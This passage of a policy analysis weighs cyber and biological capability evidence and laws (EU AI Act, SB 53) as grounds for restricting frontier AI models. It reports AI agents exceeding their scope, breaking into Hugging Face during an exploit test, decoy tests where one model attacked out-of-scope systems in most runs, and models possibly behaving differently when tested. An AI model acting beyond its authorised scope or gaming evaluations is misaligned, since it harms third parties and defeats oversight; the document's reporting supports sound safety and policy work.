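The institute warns that the range lacked active defenders and the defensive tools common on real networks, and that the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The evaluators had also told the model to attack and given it access to the network. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended businesses once it had access to their networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Many hospitals and local governments are probably closer to the weakly defended businesses.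 According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the institute has been building harder ranges with active defences.

The range may understate what the model can do in one respect. The institute stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes), and performance was still rising at that limit. An attacker with more money could let the model run longer.

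### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Test scores do not determine when a developer should hold a model back, so some companies set capability thresholds in advance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties its thresholds to severe harm, which it defines as either the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

A model has High cyber capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to cyber operations at scale. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended systems, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful in real operations. The main worry at this level is many more attacks of the kinds that already happen.

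A model has Critical capability if it passes either of two tests. The first is whether it can, without human intervention, find zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them. The second is whether it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI fears that a single person with such a model could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems.

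OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a model with High capability. For a model with Critical capability, it also needs safeguards during development, and the 2025 framework requires it to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

OpenAI had rated the cyber capability of its earlier models no higher than High. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for a coming model, Astra, and that it was pausing internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. Two days later, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra and limited its most advanced cyber abilities to selected users.

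Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in its training data, so the company built a new test from 20 serious browser flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found new flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

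This is strong evidence that Astra can defeat serious defences. It is weaker evidence that Astra meets the "many" part of the definition, since the expert tests OpenAI described covered only one browser and one operating system. Browsers and operating systems are widely used, so OpenAI's inference is reasonable, but OpenAI is judging its own model.

Later results show that a model rated Critical still cannot break into everything. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a variant of Astra for authorised security work, to a small group of vetted customers and rated it Critical as well. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla classed as high severity. It also helped them develop working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them new, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating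 system that runs much of the internet. But Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber* (2026), citing OpenAI's safety documentation, reports that the model passed only 90 of 288 challenges in the FrontierCyber test. It failed against fully hardened targets and solved none of the 15 hardest cases.

OpenAI has some incentive to avoid a Critical rating, which brings delay and expense. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing needs. But the rating is also good advertising to customers who want a powerful security tool. The company can also change its own thresholds, and by mid-August it was rewriting the framework. Executive Order 14409 sets a separate, official threshold for cyber capability.

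The tests behind the rating measured Astra with more cyber access than ordinary users get. The rating therefore shows what could happen if safeguards failed or someone stole the weights, but it doesn't measure how often the safeguards fail. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts shared models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models develop exploits, and went beyond the test. No criminal had asked them to attack Hugging Face.

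The usual argument for restricting a model is that an attacker could use it to cause harm. After the breach, OpenAI also treated unauthorised action by the model itself as a route to severe harm. This can happen during training and testing as well as after release, and vetting customers does not prevent it.

OpenAI then built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with decoy systems that a model could attack instead of doing its assigned work. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of runs. Astra, which was not involved in the breach, never tried to reach them. In a similar test in November, GPT-6 Cyber exploited an out-of-scope system in 0.07% of runs when it had no explicit safety instructions, and in no runs when it had them, according to Atom Heart Magazine.

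These are large improvements, but they come from the developer's own tests, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* reports that OpenAI still worries about this. It also reports that the company paused training of its most powerful models again in late September, after further incidents with agents, and resumed in October with the models cut off from the internet.

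The breach is good evidence for controls on how developers train and test models, but much weaker evidence for withdrawing a released model. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach. If so, the danger came from running agents without those safeguards, and withdrawing the model from hospitals would not have prevented it.

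### Discoveries that affect encryption

Cryptography protects payments, messages and medical records by scrambling them so that only someone with the right key can read them. On 2 December 2026, the US Office of the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint statement about AI's effect on cryptography. In the text the NSA published, they confirmed that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. After consulting the companies, the agencies judged that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography.

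That wording could mean a limited threat now or a wide one later. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) notes that the agencies did not say which systems the discoveries affect. The NSA sounded more worried in its own advice that day, calling the discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat", as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports. It told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which aims to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers.

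Outside experts were calmer, saying there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, although businesses should still upgrade quickly (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). Two days before the joint statement, Anthropic had published a new approach, from an unreleased Claude model, to some of the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. Several cryptographers cited in the Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* considered it very far from a practical attack. One of them, Christopher Peikert, said that Anthropic had found no improved attack on the standards themselves.

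Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed on something important and could not yet give all the details, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. Until the companies publish what they found, outsiders cannot judge whether the agencies' assessment understates or overstates the risk.

The episode complicates the case for restricting models. Anthropic's discovery came from a model it had not released, so limits on release would not have prevented it. And once a mathematical method is public, people can use it without the model that found it. Secrecy can still delay attackers while organisations upgrade, but upgrading takes years. An executive order this year moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. Even a completed upgrade cannot protect encrypted data that an adversary has already copied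 and may learn to read later.

### Time to patch, or defenders without tools

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because it judged that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. While a model is restricted, vetted defenders can use it to find software flaws, maintainers can repair them, and users can install the repairs. Fewer flaws should then remain by the time attackers get an equally capable model. How much this helps depends on how long defenders keep their lead and how quickly repairs are made and installed.

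For open-source software, repairs were slow at first. On 22 May, maintainers had still to patch 455 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported, and Anthropic had another 827 waiting to report. If all 75 patches came after the launch on 7 April, maintainers were fixing about 1.7 flaws a day:

75 patches ÷ 45 days ≈ 1.7 a day

(455 + 827) ÷ 1.7 ≈ 750 days

At that pace, clearing the known backlog would take about two years, though the true figure is probably lower. Most of the reports were recent, and Anthropic expected many patches within the usual 90 days. It also thought it was missing some patches that maintainers had made without announcing them. But some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up.

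Companies that repair their own code patch flaws much faster. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. This supports restricting only the strongest models, since defenders still had a useful model. But Anthropic concedes that generally available models miss the most sophisticated flaws.

One good search does not find every flaw. Mozilla repaired 271 in April, and by November GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 more of high severity. Some of these may be in newer code, but it seems likely that stronger models find flaws that earlier ones missed. If so, each new generation of models brings its own period of danger, and a restriction that gave enough time for the last generation may not give enough for the next.

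Opponents of restriction reply that it takes tools away from the people who fix security flaws. TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) quotes Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, as writing that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively". But his team had access under a restricted release, so its success is an argument for giving access to defenders, not to everyone. It counts most heavily against an order like the one in June 2026, which cut off vetted defenders too.

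Trusted access leaves most defenders out. After the June expansion, Glasswing had about 200 organisations, and a hospital's two-person security team was unlikely to be among them. Such a team benefits when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes software it uses, but it cannot use the best model to search its own systems. Safeguards on a public release also have drawbacks. OpenAI warned that Astra's could wrongly block legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

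Opponents also argue that attackers will use a different model. A rival model, GPT-5.5, came close to the April version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones within about a month. But GPT-5.5 is a hosted model, and an equally capable open-weight model would undermine a restriction much more.

There is little evidence on how fast open-weight models catch up in cyber tasks. The AI Security Institute's April comparison on The Last Ones covered nine models, all hosted models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If Krikorian is right about the downloadable Chinese models, they caught up roughly two months after Mythos Preview was announced. A fair test would run the leading open-weight models on the same range with the same token limit. In April the best publicly available model averaged 16 steps and the withheld one averaged 22. An open-weight model that reached 16 would have given attackers little new capability,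 though it would have freed them from safeguards and monitoring, whereas one that reached 22 would have ended the advantage Anthropic was trying to preserve.

If the lag is about two months, a restriction can still help some defenders. Two months was long enough for Mozilla to repair hundreds of flaws with a model that attackers did not have, but far too short for the volunteers with the two-year backlog, who needed more people to write and test patches.

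## Biological capability as a ground for restriction

Evidence about a model's biological capability is much more indirect than evidence about its cyber capability, even though the worst outcome in biology could be far larger. Evaluators can let a model attack a simulated company network and count how often it succeeds, but they cannot ask volunteers to make and release a pathogen. Instead, they test parts of the process separately and judge how the parts would combine.

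### From an intention to an attack

A person who intends a biological attack must choose an agent and a target, acquire materials and equipment, produce the agent, make it into a weapon and release it, all without falling ill or getting caught. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, use roughly these stages to score attack plans. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

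A language model can help most where the attacker mainly lacks knowledge. It can explain scientific papers, help someone form a plan and suggest why an experiment failed. It cannot supply materials or do the bench work, although this limit is weakening. In *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA correctly, though someone still has to own and stock the robot.

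An attack fails if any stage fails. If the stages are independent, the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each stage. With invented figures for planning, acquisition, production and release:

0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0036, or 0.36%

A model that made planning perfect would raise the total chance of success only to 0.40%, because planning was not the main obstacle. A model that doubled the chance of successful production would double the total to 0.72%. Small gains also multiply, so a model that made three stages each 1.5 times as likely to succeed would more than triple the total. A good score on one stage is therefore weak evidence of risk unless attackers were likely to fail at that stage.

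### Results on a computer and on paper

Models do very well on biology tests that need no laboratory. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that leading models score around 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with about 22% for experts. Every AI agent that Liu and colleagues tested beat the median expert on all three tasks, including one that required getting past DNA suppliers' order screening.

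Models also help beginners with this kind of work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a 2026 study of eight sets of computer-based tasks, in which novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet.

Studies of attack planning have found less evidence that language models help. Gupta and colleagues describe a test in which the research organisation RAND asked 15 teams to plan a biological attack, some with language models from 2023 and some without. The viability of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.64).

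Gupta and colleagues, who work mainly at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, ran a larger study covering all four kinds of weapon. For biology, they recruited people who had passed at least one relevant college course but had not finished a biology degree. Some planned with a search engine and others with a model, and experts graded the plans without knowing which tool had been used. The graders sometimes rated the model-assisted plans as highly as an expert's instructions. The study confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons, but this does not rule out an improvement for biological ones.

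These studies compare a model with the internet. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead compares the developer's new model, Beam, with Kimi K3, which people could already use. This is a better test of marginal risk, but the trial was too small to give a statistically significant result, and nobody checked in a laboratory whether the plans would work.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

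*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that provides the best evidence on hands-on laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on five tasks that together simulate producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, with safety training but no technical instruction. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off.

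The main endpoint was completing the three central tasks.

| Outcome | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The groups differed by one person on the main endpoint, which could easily be due to chance. The models seem to have helped people grow cells, and their users finished that task about six days sooner. People with models also got further through most of the steps the researchers tracked, even when they did not finish.

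After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval runs from people being about a quarter less likely to succeed to their being more than two and a half times as likely. Because the researchers chose this analysis at that stage, it deserves less weight than the endpoint they had registered in advance.

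The trial gives fairly strong evidence that mid-2025 models could not turn most novices into competent virologists in eight weeks. About 94% of the participants failed to complete the central tasks, whether or not they had a model. An attacker would have a harder task, because they would also have to acquire the laboratory and materials that the trial provided.

The trial is much weaker evidence that the models made no difference. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In the invented calculation of harm and cost, a restriction costing $1 billion a year was worth its cost only if the model at least doubled each attacker's chances. The trial's interval includes both a doubling and no effect, so the trial could not have settled that dispute.

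### Experts and newer models

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often cannot tell when a model is wrong or work out what to ask next. People with scientific training can do both, so the same model might help them more. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* predicts that people with basic university training in biology will gain more than complete novices, and that experts in neighbouring fields will use models to fill gaps in their knowledge. It predicts that specialists will mainly gain speed and help with troubleshooting.

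The trial could not test this properly because it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Participants with more biology experience did not benefit noticeably more in the cell-growing task, but the results cannot be extended to state laboratories. In September 2026 Anthropic's models received requests about pathogens that appeared to come from state laboratories abroad, according to enikos.gr's Greek-language report on a *New York Times* analysis.

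There is also good reason to doubt that the result holds for 2026 models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined the conversations and notebooks from the trial. They concentrated on a task that began with choices people could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as getting past the first of these choices. Only 12 of them finished the task, which made a lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle.

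The notebooks showed that only 29 people had made all the right choices by their last attempt. If the 12 successes came from those 29, the success rate in the hands-on part was as high as 41%, not 21%. Many of the others failed before their manual skill mattered, partly because the models gave them wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

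The 41% is probably too optimistic for novices in general, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. But the reanalysis weakens the idea that the need for hands-on skill will protect the public however good the models become. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this claim. More than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to depend on skills usually learned from a mentor. However, nearly everyone failed the other central tasks.

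No similar trial with current models appears to be public as of early December 2026, although Reflection reports that it is in the early stages of laboratory trials. The UK set up an AI Biosecurity Lab in late 2026, with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Part of the lab's purpose is to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

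### Acting because nobody can rule out the danger

Developers adopted safeguards without waiting for laboratory trials. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which it intended for models that could substantially help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports that the company could not rule out that Opus 4 was such a model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company's modelling suggested such help "might be possible", according to a press report that Longterm Wiki reproduces.

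OpenAI made a similar choice when it launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025. It treated the product as having High biological capability as a precaution, without definite evidence that a novice could use it to cause severe harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* indicates that the High rating was still in place in 2026 for a model whose biological uplift the paper describes as "modest".

These decisions reverse the usual burden of proof, because the developer adds safeguards unless evidence shows that the model is below the threshold. This makes a large difference when the evidence is weak. The table shows the results of applying the usual rule and the precautionary rule to the pooled estimate from the trial by Hong and colleagues (1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62).

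| Threshold: the model makes success at a typical task | Act only if the danger is shown | Act unless the danger is ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| At all more likely | No action | Action |
| Twice as likely | No action | Action |
| Three times as likely | No action | No action |

Neither rule is right for every measure, because the cost of the measure matters too. In the earlier invented example, a dangerous model added $4 billion a year in expected harm. Withdrawing it at a cost of $1 billion would be worthwhile only if the chance that it really was dangerous exceeded 25%:

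$1 billion ÷ $4 billion = 25%

A filter that cost $20 million and stopped half of the added harm would be worthwhile at a chance of just 1%:

$20 million ÷ (0.5 × $4 billion) = 1%

If developers cannot rule out that a model has dangerous biological capabilities, they have good reason to add a filter that rarely disrupts legitimate use, but that uncertainty alone is a poor reason to take the model away from hospitals. Anthropic and OpenAI both kept their products available and added safeguards.

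A rule of this kind also changes the incentive to test. Narayanan and Kapoor worried that developers avoid strong tests because they might discover a danger. If safeguards stay until a developer rules the danger out, the developer has a reason to test well. But some dangers may be impossible to rule out, so the safeguards could stay indefinitely. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* warns that a model may do worse if it recognises that it is being tested, which makes a reassuring result harder to trust.

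### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons, which normally require rare expertise.

Anthropic changed the wording of its CB-2 threshold in 2026. The old wording covered models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert backing. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold now requires a model that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording looks harder to meet. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos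 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which might have been enough to cross the threshold under the old wording.

In September 2026, Anthropic (2026) treated its new leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having CB-1 capability but judged it below CB-2. Expert testers found that it struggled to produce original ideas. It sometimes misrepresented papers because it relied on their abstracts, and it made scientific errors that people without the right expertise did not notice. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace scarce experts.

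This is a reasonable conclusion about replacing experts, but it doesn't show how much the model speeds up a team that already has experts. The CB-2 judgement also depends heavily on tests run by people, as MCNAIR notes in an outside review of the same finding for Claude Mythos 5.1. Such tests are slow and expensive, and different experts might reach different verdicts.

Anthropic nevertheless gave Opus 5.5 broader biology safeguards than CB-1 alone requires, restricting some research abilities that are useful for both medicine and weapons. The smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5, which the company also treats as CB-1, has only the narrower filters aimed at weapons. The company thus set safeguards according to how close it thought each model was to the next threshold.

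Even for CB-1, Anthropic admits that it is hard to be fully confident whether any model has crossed the threshold. A government that used the same threshold to order a model's withdrawal would be acting on a judgement that the developer calls conservative. The broader filters can also block useful medical research. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use, told The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information used to make a bioweapon also helps to make an antidote or a vaccine.

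### Models that design biology

A biological design model learns mainly from data about DNA, proteins or cells instead of ordinary text. It can propose a protein that does not exist in nature, but it usually cannot explain a paper or tell a beginner why an experiment failed, so it mainly suits trained biologists. A general-purpose model can help someone who knows much less, including by helping them use a biological design model.

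Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks chatbots have had a relatively limited effect on biological risk so far, but that this could change as models built for biology develop, according to enikos.gr. Much of the recent attention has gone to Evo and Evo 2, which researchers used to generate whole genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not humans. The models generated 700,000 candidates. Researchers built 285, and 16 produced viable viruses, according to TechRadar's *A human subject has been injected with an AI-designed virus* (2026).

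The novelty of those viruses is disputed. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, eukaryote (2026), a blogger with academic experience of bacteriophages, compares the result to a language model closely paraphrasing a famous poem it has learned. On that view, the experiment shows little about designing something truly new, though the blogger still wants such work to stop. The work also has medical interest. TechRadar reports that Radical Numerics, a company founded by members of the Evo team, has had AI-designed bacteriophages given to a patient with a drug-resistant infection, but has not published the outcome.

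The boundary between general-purpose models and specialised design models is becoming less clear. Anthropic tests its general-purpose models on protein design, and Mythos 5.1 scored 46.0% on one such test, compared with 20.2% for Claude Sonnet 5. A rule that covered only one kind of model would miss either Evo, which is a specialised model, or the protein-design ability of general-purpose models.

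ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins, shows how the second gap can arise. A user gives ESM3 partial information about a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could plausibly make four of them easier. They acknowledge that this judgement is subjective, and they cite work by Peppin and colleagues, who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk.

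The EU's AI Act imposes the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk only on general-purpose models, which it defines as displaying "significant generality" and being able to competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. ESM3 performs many tasks, but all of them concern proteins, and the Act does not specify whether variety within one science is enough. One of the Act's explanatory recitals suggests that a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data in a certain way. Even the smallest ESM3, with 1.4 billion parameters, seems to fit that description.

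The European Commission's guidelines, however, suggest that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 generates proteins, so it does not appear to meet this test. The guidelines are not binding and call for a case-by-case assessment, but Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the EU AI Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present.

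The smallest version may fail the computing test as well. Qureshi and colleagues give its training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 operations, well above the guideline. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, here 771 billion:

6 × 1.4 billion × 771 billion ≈ 6.5 × 10^21

6 × 98 billion × 771 billion ≈ 4.5 × 10^23

The published figure is much closer to the second result, so it probably belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. The smallest version appears to be the furthest from the EU's guideline, at about one-fifteenth of it. Anyone can download this version, so it would be the hardest to withdraw. The two larger versions are available only through an interface with safety filters.

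The definition may still be right, because one that covered every model that performs many tasks within one science could impose duties on weather models that pose no comparable danger. But a regulator worried about biological weapons would do better to ask what a biological model can do than whether it produces language. Restricting ESM3 would also not harm the hospital's scribe, which does not run on it.

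### Biology and cyber compared

Both domains can justify restrictions, but for rather different reasons.

| | Cyberattack | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of harm | Minutes to days once an exploit works | Slow to prepare; an outbreak can then spread for months |
| Reversibility | Partial: victims can restore data but not secrets | Deaths are permanent, and an outbreak may be impossible to recall |
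| Availability of a fix | A patch, often within weeks | A vaccine or treatment, if one exists and people can get it |
| Physical barriers | Few | Materials, equipment, a laboratory and practical skill |
| Direct evidence of capability | Strong: models complete simulated attacks and find real flaws | Mixed: strong on computer tasks, weak in the laboratory |

Biological and cyber capabilities differ most clearly in the evidence for them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that cyber ranges measure the chance of success directly, while biological uplift is "more ambiguous, uneven, and stage-specific". Real incidents also differ. AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, whereas Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an agent has started a biological weapons project on its own. There is little doubt that some groups would use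 AI help with weapons. The Irish Times reports research showing that Boko Haram militants used several chatbots for tasks that included designing explosive devices, which is evidence of motive and weak safeguards but not of biological skill.

On strength of evidence alone, governments should restrict models for their cyber capability long before they do so for biology, but a biological attack could do far more damage. In the invented example, each successful attack did $10 billion of damage. If a pandemic did $10 trillion, a model could add the same expected harm by raising each attacker's chance of success by only a thousandth as much. No trial of 153 people, or even of 15,300, could detect so small a change. Waiting for direct proof in biology could therefore mean waiting for an attack. However, the same arithmetic can make almost any model look too dangerous if someone assumes a large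 enough disaster. The best reason to resist that conclusion is that physical barriers keep the number of capable attackers small.

A short restriction is also less useful in biosecurity than in cybersecurity. A two-month delay can help defenders repair software, but it would make little difference to vaccine production or disease surveillance, and most human vulnerabilities to infection would remain. A biological restriction may therefore have to last for years, and the burden on lawful users would grow over that time.

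Few people outside the life sciences need detailed help with dangerous pathogens, so a filter can block such help without affecting a hospital's clinical notes or a bank's software. This favours restricting the biological capability instead of the whole model. Cyber capability is harder to restrict separately, because finding a software flaw and fixing it take much the same skill.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer enforce a filter. A precautionary test is therefore most valuable before a biologically capable model's weights become public. Waiting for a laboratory trial delays release by a few months if the result is reassuring, whereas a developer that publishes first cannot act on a bad result.

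## How laws separate national-security risks from harms in one sector

A government that wants to delay a model's release or withdraw it from use needs a legal definition of the danger. Legislators can base that definition on a list of named dangers, a minimum size of harm, a minimum scale of model, or the limits of a particular authority's powers. Most laws combine several of these.

A list of dangers, such as chemical and biological weapons, shows developers what to test for, but it leaves out any danger that nobody thought to include, however large. The list can also be very short, as in Executive Order 14409, which concerns only cyber capability.

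A size-of-harm test counts deaths, injuries or financial losses, so it can treat a biological virus and a software fault alike. The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed one version of the state's frontier AI bill that set the threshold at 100 people and a later version that set it at 50. Many of these tests also apply to harm that has not yet happened, so someone has to predict its size.

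A scale test classifies a model by measures such as how much computation went into training it or how many customers it has. Developers can usually work these out before release, without having to resolve questions about biology. But scale is only a rough guide to danger, since a small model trained on viral genomes could be more dangerous than a large one trained on novels.

The limits of an authority's powers matter even when lawmakers did not have AI in mind. For example, a medicines regulator cannot withdraw the AI model that a medical product runs on. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, prohibitions address what someone does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. Authorities generally cannot enforce a prohibition on use until someone has misused the system.

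### Systemic risk and high-risk uses in the EU

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for dangerous uses and dangerous models. Annex III lists the uses, which include biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, hiring, access to essential services such as credit, policing, migration, courts, and elections. A system built for one of these purposes, such as a lender's credit-scoring tool, is generally "high-risk", whatever model it runs on. The hospital's scribe is not on the list, so whether it counts as high-risk depends mainly on medical-device law.

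Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and significantly affects the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model.

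Article 51 determines which models are subject to these rules. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII. One criterion is reach, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. Another is the type of data the model handles, and Qureshi and colleagues point out that the annex gives biological sequences as an example. The Commission could therefore designate a protein-design model like ESM3 even though its training fell below the threshold, but only if the model counted as general-purpose, which is doubtful.

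Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, names four risks that signatories must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyber offence
- loss of control over the model
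- harmful manipulation of people

Systemic risk is much wider than national security, because public security is only one of the interests listed in Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act, alongside others such as public health and fundamental rights. A company that used a model to manipulate millions of customers could create a systemic risk without threatening any state. Signatories to the Code also commit to looking for risks beyond the four it specifies, so discrimination that spread from one model into many products might qualify.

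The EU had little choice about this breadth. Its treaties leave national security to the member states, and the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for national security. The EU wrote the Act mainly to regulate its internal market, so the definition starts with effects on the market. A member state that considered a particular model a security threat could still act under its own law.

### California, New York and Illinois

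California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, is narrower. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

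- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition requires both a threshold level of harm and one of the specified kinds of conduct. A model that contributed to 1,000 deaths through bad medical advice would not meet it. Summaries such as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* can obscure this because they list the thresholds and the kinds of conduct as if they were alternatives.

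The definition also treats biology and cyber differently. It covers a model that helps a person make a biological weapon, but it covers a model that helps with a cyberattack only if the model acts largely on its own, because the first item doesn't include cyber weapons. This gap is surprising because the law's opening findings mention AI-enabled hacking. It matters less as models carry out more of an intrusion unaided, as Mythos Preview did on the 32-step range, but it remains for attacks in which a person stays closely involved.

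SB 53 excludes information that the public can already get, in much the same form, from "a source other than a foundation model" (roughly, a general-purpose model). This marginal-risk test compares a model with sources such as textbooks and websites but not with other foundation models, so a developer cannot rely on the exclusion just because a rival's model provides the same information. The exclusion also covers only information. Advice on why a particular experiment failed probably has no close public equivalent, even if every fact in it is in a library.

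SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The legislature acknowledged in the law that smaller or less advanced models may one day pose such risks and that it might need to legislate again. SB 53 requires developers to publish and report information, with fines for violations, but it does not authorise anyone to switch a model off.

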